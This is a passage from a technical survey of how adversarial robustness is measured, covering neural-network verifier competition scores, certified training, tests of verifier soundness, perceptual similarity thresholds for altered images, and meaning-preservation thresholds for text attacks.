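| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors, although its developers had created it in only two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The penalty for one wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. SobolBox takes advantage of this by sampling a network's outputs, searching for the extremes and declaring the property proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong, so they aren't certificates. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs.

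The zero floor also limits the penalty for wrong answers. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. These reduced its score there to zero, but hundreds more would not have lowered it further. NeuralSAT is only 5% behind PyRAT in the official scores, whereas adding up the raw points over all benchmarks would give NeuralSAT 12,270 and PyRAT 26,790.

The count of wrong answers combines false proofs and invalid counterexamples, which a user would want to see separately. A false proof can lead someone to trust a vulnerable network, whereas anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

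Proofs and counterexamples earn the same points, but proofs are harder to produce. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD attack and then calculates bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so this benchmark can hardly distinguish between the leading verifiers any more.

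The scores also do not reflect speed. On one ACAS Xu instance, PyRAT took 2.1 seconds and ACT, another entry, took 99.3, and both earned 10 points. Ignoring speed is reasonable for a one-off safety check, but less so for a developer who has to verify thousands of images after every training run.

### When timeouts leave accuracy unknown

One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six image classifiers whose training made them easier to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The upper end of each range in the table is the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out, assuming the network classifies all of those correctly.

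| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 34.6–35.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 27.8–30.2% |
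| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 28.4–32.4% |

Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, that is about 35 days of machine time without an answer. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, these properties alone could take up to 347 days, and some might still time out.

The timeouts matter most for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the standard network leads by almost six points in certified accuracy but the wide network could be more robust. If the same share of timed-out images were robust for both networks, the wide network would overtake the standard one once that share passed about 74%. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, but at 8/255 they are so narrow that the difference hardly matters.

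Certified accuracy therefore depends on the time limit and the hardware, much as a certified radius under randomized smoothing depends on the number of noisy copies. If the timeout rate is reported alongside certified accuracy, readers can calculate the range in which robust accuracy must lie. A stronger attack on the timed-out images could lower the upper end of that range with much less computation than continuing to search for proofs.

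The organizers used 60 of these properties in the competition, including 18 of the timeouts. The benchmark's creator had selected the 60 to cover a wide range of difficulty. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as either of the other two, but no proofs. Because the sample was deliberately hard, these solve rates don't estimate the share of ordinary test images that a verifier can settle.

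### Moving the cost into training

Certified training changes the network so that its robustness takes less computation to prove. It minimizes a loss calculated from a proved bound on the margin, whereas adversarial training uses the loss on attacked images. The leading methods get this bound from intervals, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

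The two-neuron network shows the difference. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

| Loss | Margin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, at the original input | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial, at the worst input | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Verified, from the interval bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The network is already robust, but the verified loss is high because the interval bound is loose. Training could lower this loss by changing the weight on h₂ from −1 to −0.4. The interval bound would then be 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the fastest method could prove robustness in one pass without splitting. But the network would make less use of h₂, which it may need to tell other images apart. Restrictions like this throughout a large network reduce its clean accuracy.

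Training methods differ in how they limit this loss of accuracy. The original interval method starts with the clean loss and gradually shifts to the verified loss, while slowly increasing the budget over hundreds of passes through the data. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging input and calculates intervals over a small box around it, not over the whole region. The resulting loss isn't a valid bound, but it doesn't have to be, because a verifier checks the finished network separately. MTL-IBP, which produced the six classifiers in the previous table, mixes the two losses:

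loss = α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the error probability in randomized smoothing. At α = 0.5, the example network's loss is 0.72. A lower α brings the method closer to adversarial training, which usually gives better clean accuracy but makes proofs harder. This may explain why the CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 have higher clean accuracy and more timeouts than those for 8/255, although the smaller budget also makes the task easier.

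Surprisingly, such loose bounds work best in training. Li and colleagues mention a conjecture that the interval loss changes more smoothly than the losses from tighter bounds and is therefore easier to minimize.

The drop in clean accuracy can be large. The two CIFAR-10 networks for 8/255 classify about 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench. Differences in network size and training data probably explain some of this gap.

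Verification can still be slow after certified training, as the 35 days of timeouts show. Developers also have to try many training settings, and Kaulen and colleagues consider it infeasible to run a complete verifier on every candidate. They use a fast incomplete method to guide the search and a complete verifier for the final assessment. This saves a lot of time, but the search could favour networks that suit the incomplete method over equally robust networks that are harder to verify.

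### Testing verifiers with known answers

A verifier's running time matters only if its proofs are correct. VNN-COMP normally detects a false proof only when another verifier finds a valid counterexample, so an error can go unnoticed if none does. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 100% of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other entry found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

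In a similar case from the 2026 results, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had already removed the images that a strong attack could break, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's 77 extra proofs may be a real advance, but the competition offers no independent check of them, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. ACT's total also reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

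Zhou and colleagues test verifiers for bugs by building networks with known adversarial examples. They choose a point near the edge of the allowed region and train the network to misclassify it. They also use adversarial training to make the network robust elsewhere, so that ordinary attacks don't find the planted point. They keep only the points that survive AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier that reports any of these instances as robust has a bug.

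The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both falsely reported robustness on all nine instances with planted counterexamples. Both relied on the same software library, which mishandled a type of layer that averages neighbouring values. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that agreement between verifiers is weak evidence when they share code. Marabou's 2023 version gave false proofs on 90% to 100% of the planted instances in the vision transformers.

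VNN-COMP 2026 included a new version of this test with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 59 but answered the other one incorrectly, so it scored below Vibecheck, which solved 53 with no wrong answers. NeuralSAT solved 27 and gave eight wrong answers.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, converts 100 satisfiability puzzles with known answers into networks. Four verifiers solved all 100, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. NNV made no errors and found the 50 counterexamples, but it proved none of the other 50 properties. A verifier can avoid false proofs by rarely attempting a proof, so its error count is informative only alongside the number of proofs it completed.

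Rounding makes it hard to define even what counts as a verifier's error. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. When the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples, more of them counted as valid, so more proofs counted as false. The number of SobolBox's answers counted as wrong rose from 55 to 437, and two other verifiers swapped places in the ranking.

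The 2026 rules require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. A counterexample that misses the required output by at most 0.0001 still earns full points but can't invalidate another verifier's proof, so two verifiers can give opposite answers to a borderline instance and both receive credit.

The organizers eventually want to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. At present, running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but a claim of robustness usually depends on trusting the verifier's code.

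## Similarity thresholds for altered images

The certificates and robustness curves so far all rely on norm distances such as L2 and L-infinity, which compare two images one colour value at a time, but people don't see images that way. If a 32-by-32 picture whose left half is black and right half white is shifted one pixel to the right, one column of 32 pixels turns from white to black, so 96 colour values change by their full range. The L-infinity distance is 255/255 and the L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, far above the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) calls the one-pixel shift a classic example of how these distances fail.

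Recolouring causes the same problem. If every pixel's red value rises by 12 levels, the picture gets a slightly warmer tint that few people would notice. The L-infinity distance is 12/255 and the L2 distance is 12/255 × √1,024, or about 1.5, so both are over the limit.

Raising the L2 budget to 9.8 would cover the shift, but it would also let an attacker change all 3,072 values by 45 levels each, which would fill the picture with obvious noise. Researchers have therefore looked for similarity scores that follow human judgement more closely, and for a similarity threshold, the cut-off beyond which an altered image no longer counts as the same image.

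### Three threat models

A norm-bounded attacker can make any change within a budget measured by a norm distance.

An imperceptible attack can change an image in any way that people don't notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, write this limit as d\*(x, x̃) ≤ ε\*. The distance d\* is how different the original image x and the altered image x̃ look to people, and ε\* is the distance at which people start to notice the change, which can vary from image to image.

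An unrestricted attacker can use any image that people still label correctly. This threat model allows a bright sticker on a stop sign because people still recognize the sign, but the imperceptible threat model rules it out because people can see the sticker.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses "unrestricted" more narrowly, also requiring that the altered image doesn't look edited. On average, people must rate altered images as about as real as untouched ones. This test differs from Laidlaw and colleagues'. A red car repainted blue clearly differs from the original photograph, but someone who sees only the blue car has no reason to suspect an edit.

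### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches at the same position in two images. It scores each pair of patches on brightness, contrast and structure, then averages the scores over the whole image. Identical images score 1.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes the two images:

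1. Run each image through a trained classifier and record the activations of several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one per channel.
2. Scale every list to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long vector φ(x), and measure the straight-line distance between the two vectors.

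d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Suppose the network has one layer with one position and two channels. Activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. The distance depends only on the pattern of activations, not their overall strength, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which both become (0.6, 0.8), have a distance of zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this version. The original LPIPS also gives each channel a learned weight and adds up squared distances without taking the square root. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means different things in the two versions.

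The LPIPS weights come from a test in which people see a reference image and two distorted copies and pick the copy that looks closer. Kettunen and colleagues report that L2 and SSIM agree with these choices about 63% of the time, while two versions of LPIPS agree 68.7% and 70.1% of the time. People score 73.9%, so LPIPS closes between half and two thirds of the gap between the simpler metrics and people.

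### Turning a distance into a threat model

A distance d and a threshold ε define a threat model in which the attacker can replace an image x with any image x̃ that satisfies d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. When d is LPIPS, this set is harder to search than a norm ball because its boundary depends on a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks to search it. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) is PGD with LPIPS in place of a norm distance. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) subtracts a penalty from its objective when the image exceeds the threshold, and makes the penalty ten times larger if the resulting image is still outside.

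The evaluator must also choose which network computes the distance. A self-bounded attack uses the model under attack, while an externally bounded attack uses a separate network. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both on one model for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with every tenth class. AlexNet, an older image classifier, gives distances about twice as large as the model's own, so they set the threshold at 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for the model. LPA reduced accuracy to 39.6% using the model's own distances and to 2.4% using AlexNet's.

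One likely reason is that an altered image that changes a model's answer also changes the model's internal activations, which increases the distance from the original image when those activations are used to measure it. Thresholds measured with a model's own activations also differ from model to model, so Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet to measure distance whenever they compare models.

Here too, a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. With AlexNet as the similarity measure, changing how PPGD moves images back inside the threshold lowered the same model's accuracy from 45.2% to 28.7%.

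### Asking people where the threshold lies

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a same-or-different task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, to find out which changes people notice. Participants saw an ordinary photograph and an adversarial version of it for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then chose "same" or "different".

The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each and collected 14,000 annotations of 2,800 pairs. Some extra pairs showed the same image twice, and participants called 4.1% of these pairs "different". The table gives the share of "different" answers for the altered pairs.

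| Attack | What it changes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8/255) | Every colour value slightly | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | Colour values, within a total | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | The compressed form of the image | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | Shapes, by warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | Colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | Anything | 7% | 9% | 25% |
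| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | Anything | 14% | 27% | 45% |

False alarms distort the low percentages most. If people also answer "different" for 4.1% of the pairs whose change they can't see, an 11% result means they noticed the change in about 7% of pairs. By this measure, the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 is close to imperceptible at a quick glance, but 8/255 isn't. People would probably notice more with a longer look.

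Laidlaw and colleagues then compared these percentages with the average LPIPS distance for each attack. Using AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94. This strongly supports LPIPS as a measure of how visible a type of attack is on average, but it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts which individual altered images people will notice.

### One scale for several kinds of attack

Norm distances give very different values to warping, recolouring and noise that people notice about equally often, so no single norm budget suits all of them. LPIPS gives them similar values, so in principle one threshold can cover every kind of attack, and a defence trained within it should resist attacks that were not used in training.

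The calibration is rough. Laidlaw and colleagues describe attacks with the same label as similarly visible, but the visibility of medium attacks ranges from 9% to 42%. At the same LPIPS threshold of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's.

The paper uses two summary measures. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. Unseen mean accuracy is the model's average accuracy under the attacks it wasn't trained against. Suppose one attack makes the model misclassify only the first five of ten images, and another only the last five. Mean accuracy is 50%, but union accuracy is zero. Union accuracy is the better measure if an attacker can choose the method for each image.

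Laidlaw and colleagues tested a defence called perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which trains on images from a faster version of LPA. These were the ImageNet-100 results, with the first five attacks in the previous table at medium strength:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Unseen mean | Accuracy under LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
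| One of the five attacks at random | 78.6% | 0.9% | not given | 0.2% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 32.5% | 46.4% | 2.4% |

PAT had by far the highest union accuracy without training on any of the five attacks. Its lead in average accuracy against unseen attacks is exaggerated, because the published averages match the individual results only if LPA counts as unseen for every model except the PAT ones, and LPA defeats almost every model. Without LPA, the unseen average for L2 training rises from 31.5% to 39.2%.

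PAT's advantage was also smaller on CIFAR-10. Self-bounded PAT had a union accuracy of 21.9%, and a model trained on the worst attack for each image had 21.4%, although it took about four times as long to train. PAT with AlexNet reached 27.8%, but its clean accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the model trained on the worst attacks.

### How a learned distance can be fooled

The main objection to LPIPS is that it relies on a neural network, so adversarial examples can fool it too. If LPIPS is small for two images that look different, the threshold allows visibly altered images, and the model looks less robust than it is. If LPIPS is large for two images that look the same, the threshold excludes some invisible attacks, and the model looks more robust than it is.

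Kettunen and colleagues produced both errors. For the first, they added slight noise to a photograph and took the LPIPS distance between the two versions as their limit. They then altered the photograph to make it more like an unrelated picture while staying within that limit. Across 30 photographs, the altered images were on average about 16 times as far from the originals in L2 distance as the noisy copies were. For the second, they limited the L2 change and raised the LPIPS distance as far as they could. Under one version of LPIPS, the nearly identical images were then 3.1 times as far apart as two different photographs from the set.

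In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) found the second error across almost the whole ImageNet-100 validation set. Changes of at most 0.05 per colour value pushed LPIPS above 0.5, which they treat as the point where people notice a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues' study weakens this evidence. People in that study noticed 39% of the L-infinity changes at 8/255, and 0.05 is larger, at almost 13/255. The study also doesn't support 0.5 as the point where changes become visible, since people noticed only 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's at that value. Kettunen and colleagues' results don't depend on either number, so the basic objection still holds.

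### Hardened and provably stable distances

Kettunen and colleagues' E-LPIPS makes the LPIPS distance harder to fool by applying the same random changes to both images, such as shifts, flips, colour swaps, dimming and shrinking, and averaging the distance over many draws. They recommend at least 300 draws for a precise value. Against E-LPIPS, the first attack moved images only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, down from 16 times, even though it took the random changes into account. Agreement with people's choices stayed at 69.2%.

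Random changes like these have not been enough to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a distance is easier to defend because an attacker must control all of the network's internal activations, but only has to change the output to fool a classifier. Ghazanfari and colleagues doubt that averaging is enough, so they trained their metric, R-LPIPS, on attacked images. On one group of image pairs, an attack within 8/255 reduced LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 74.8%.

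Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to attack the PAT models. Under LPA, the CIFAR-10 model trained with AlexNet kept 9.8% accuracy when LPIPS was the limit and 0.2% when R-LPIPS was. Under PPGD, the figures were 26.6% and 4.3%. Both limits were 0.5, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller values to the same small changes, so its limit may have allowed larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes as invisible and show examples, but a fair comparison would match the two limits by how often people notice the changes.

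A stronger reply is a distance with a proved limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the vector φ(x) never moves by more than K times the L2 change in the image. Then, for any added change δ,

|d(x, y + δ) − d(x, y)| ≤ K‖δ‖₂

If K is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an altered image is at a distance of 0.3 from the original, no further change with an L2 length below 0.2 can push it over the threshold. Ordinary LPIPS has no useful limit of this kind, partly because it scales lists of activations to length 1, which magnifies tiny differences when the activations are all close to zero.

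Such a proof prevents only the second error. A network that produced the same vector for every image would be perfectly stable but would put a cat and a lorry at distance zero. The proof also relies on the L2 norm again. The one-pixel shift has an L2 length of 9.8, so the limit gives almost no information about it. A provably stable distance therefore still needs testing against human judgement.

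### Setting thresholds by difficulty: ImageNet-UA

Researchers can also set thresholds by how hard an attack is to defend against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) does this in ImageNet-UA, a test suite of attacks that defences aren't supposed to train on. The original six attacks are L1 changes, warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, and artificial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture).

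For each attack and strength, they first found the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack could achieve, abbreviated ATA. They then picked six strengths per attack whose ATA values came closest to those of the L-infinity attack. A model's score against one attack is

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of the six ATA values)

If specialised training gives accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, and the model under test scores 60%, 45%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the model's UAR is 100 × 165/330, or 50. The mUAR is the mean UAR over the six attacks.

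As with norm budgets, whether a model seems robust can depend on the strength of the attack. One model trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist small warps but failed against large ones. Training against stronger L-infinity attacks also stopped improving the mUAR at some point. When the training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the UAR against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the mUAR fell from 42.3 to 37.5. The best L2-trained model had an mUAR of 50.7.

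In 2023 a larger team revised the paper, keeping its title and original date. This version (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) offers 19 attacks at three strengths. Its main score, UA2, is the average accuracy over eight core attacks at medium strength. The team also asked people to label the images, to check that they kept their meaning. Raters chose the right label for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. They did worst on Glitch, an attack that greys out the image and shifts its colours in horizontal bands, labelling 80.2% of those images correctly and marking 16% as too corrupted. The check suits the unrestricted threat model, since people could recognise the object even when the alteration was obvious.

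| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | Under PGD at 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

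The two ResNet-50 models with adversarial training rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no robustness to PGD but scores higher than both on UA2, so robust accuracy under a norm is a poor substitute for UA2.

DINOv2's first place is less certain. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, which is a common sign that the attack is failing. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack on it, accuracy dropped to zero at every budget. The UA2 attacks also search with PGD, so they may also overestimate DINOv2's robustness.

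The revision also tested PAT, on ImageNet-100. It scored 26.2% on UA2, only slightly more than the 25.0% for L2 training. PAT's large lead in union accuracy evidently depended on the choice of attacks and on counting the worst one for each image.

### Attacks made with diffusion models

Newer unrestricted attacks often use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The attacker alters the model's internal representation of an image, so the result can differ from the original in thousands of pixels and still look natural. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats attack success and similarity to the original as conflicting goals and handles them in separate stages.

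No standard threshold exists for comparing these attacks. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) tests its own attack at several strengths because the distortion of rival methods is hard to align. It plots success rate against LPIPS and reports at least 1.19 times the rivals' average success rate at a lower LPIPS. This is better than choosing one convenient strength, but the comparison depends on how well LPIPS measures similarity for such images.

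Fazlija and colleagues had 346 participants each rate 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without seeing the originals next to them. An attack passes if a statistical test gives positive evidence that the average ratings of its images and the real ones differ by less than 0.2. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the study might just have too few participants to detect one.

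The target was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. All six attacks failed the human test:

| Attack | Method | Success against the model | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
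| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Which attack looks strongest depends on the threshold. If a benchmark accepted gaps of up to 1.5, only AdvPP would qualify, with 8.1% success. The strongest qualifying attack would be ACA at 2.0 and DiffAttack at 2.5. With no limit, it would be NCF, which succeeds 92.2% of the time but uses colours that people easily recognise as fake. No attack qualifies at the study's own threshold of 0.2. Subtler changes might fool a model without adversarial training, so these gaps may not apply to easier targets.

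A combined ranking from eight automatic scores nearly reversed the human ranking, putting NCF first and ACA last. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 similarity measures, including LPIPS and SSIM, with people's ratings of individual images. The best, TOPIQ, reached a correlation of 0.46 for SemAdv but stayed below 0.3 for the other five attacks. None of the measures was reliable across all six.

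These correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found. Laidlaw and colleagues compared averages for whole attacks and asked whether an image differed from its original, whereas Fazlija and colleagues compared single images and asked whether each looked edited. Some of the low correlations could also come from noisy data, since NCF images received fewer than two ratings each on average. Too few ratings can't explain the AdvPP results, though, because no measure had a correlation above 0.1 even with about ten ratings per image. The evidence therefore gives reasonable support for using LPIPS as a rough scale for visible differences, but very little for using it to test whether an image looks real.

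Human studies cost about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a substitute, which cost under $5. It rated 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the attacks as modified, but only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack people also found hardest to spot.

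## Text and prompts: thresholds of meaning and measures of attack effort

An attacker can change every colour value in a photograph by an amount too small to see, but a reader can see every altered letter in a text. The number of changes is also a poor guide to how much a text's meaning has changed. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while "Don't bother seeing it" and "This film is a waste of time" give the same advice with no words in common.

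Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define a successful attack on text as a change that fools the model and also meets stated constraints. Four automatic tests are common:

- Edit distance is the number of letters that someone has to insert, delete or replace. Some papers use the share of words changed instead.
- Word-vector similarity compares a word with its replacement. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
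- Sentence-encoder similarity is the same cosine for whole texts, after a neural network has turned each text into one vector.
- A grammar checker counts the errors that the change introduces.

For two vectors u and v, the cosine is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Even a perfect test of whether an edit preserves meaning would not suit every task. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label for a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's.

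### A high score for a changed meaning

TextFooler, one of the two attacks that Morris and colleagues examined, replaces words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. One film review praised "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", and the classifier switched its answer from positive to negative. But "pompous" is a criticism, so the new answer is arguably correct.

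A simplified calculation shows how such a pair can get a high similarity score. Suppose a sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The full review has 13 words, and 11 stay the same. TextFooler required a cosine of at least 0.5 between a word and its replacement, so assume a cosine of exactly 0.5 for each of the two swaps. The similarity of the sentences is then (11 + 0.5 + 0.5)/13, or 0.92.

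Longer texts make the problem worse. If one word in a 100-word review is replaced by an unrelated one, the same calculation gives 0.99, even if that word determined the verdict. Real encoders also account for word order and context. On a standard test of sentence pairs, scores from TextFooler's encoder correlate with human ratings at 0.78, so they are useful on average but can still be wrong for many individual pairs.

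### How people judged the altered texts

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set the threshold at an average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. The wording of the question matters, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

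They then used human ratings to set stricter thresholds. They raised the minimum cosine similarity for single words from 0.5 to 0.9. For whole texts, they tried five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, at which people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table compares attacks on the language model BERT by TextFooler and by this stricter version.

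| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Attack success, original | Attack success, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | not given | not given | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | not given | not given | 95.1% | 14.8% |

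The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, attack success rose again to between 53% and 87%, compared with 23% to 45% without the sentence threshold. Removing the grammar check raised attack success by less than two percentage points.

Differences in thresholds can also distort comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack had the slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% versus 91.1% with the loose thresholds and 12.0% versus 10.6% with the strict ones. TextFooler's higher reported success rate came from looser limits, but it did need far fewer queries to the model.

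Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The result doesn't extend to other rewordings. A strict threshold also rejects some harmless changes, and a better search or a full paraphrase might succeed where single-word swaps fail. The threshold is also approximate, because an average rating of 4 still allows individual texts with a changed meaning, and in the first study only about half of the ten judges typically chose the same point on the scale.

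### How many automatic attacks stay valid

AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts for language models, counts a text as valid if people still give the original answer, even if its meaning has changed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, state that around 90% of the examples from most attack algorithms either change the meaning or mislead people as well as models.

Their own filtering results don't support a figure that high. They first discarded every example that failed to fool two other models, then word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. Five human annotators reviewed the rest. They kept an example if at least four annotators gave the original answer. The table shows the average results for five word-level attacks, as percentages of the successful examples.

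| Task | Failed on other models | Too many words changed | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejection rate among those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| Implication (MNLI) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Implication (RTE) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
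| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 68% |

A text that fools one model but not two others can still be a valid adversarial example for the first. The last column is therefore the better estimate. By that estimate, the invalid or ambiguous share is between half and three quarters, which is still high enough to make an unfiltered attack success rate unreliable.

The same filtering affects what AdvGLUE measures. DeBERTa, the best model in the paper, averaged 60.9 on AdvGLUE, compared with 92.7 on the original tasks. But the benchmark consists mostly of fixed texts, many of them selected because they fooled three earlier models. An attacker who targets DeBERTa directly could lower the score further, so 60.9 isn't DeBERTa's robust accuracy.

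### Language models as judges of meaning

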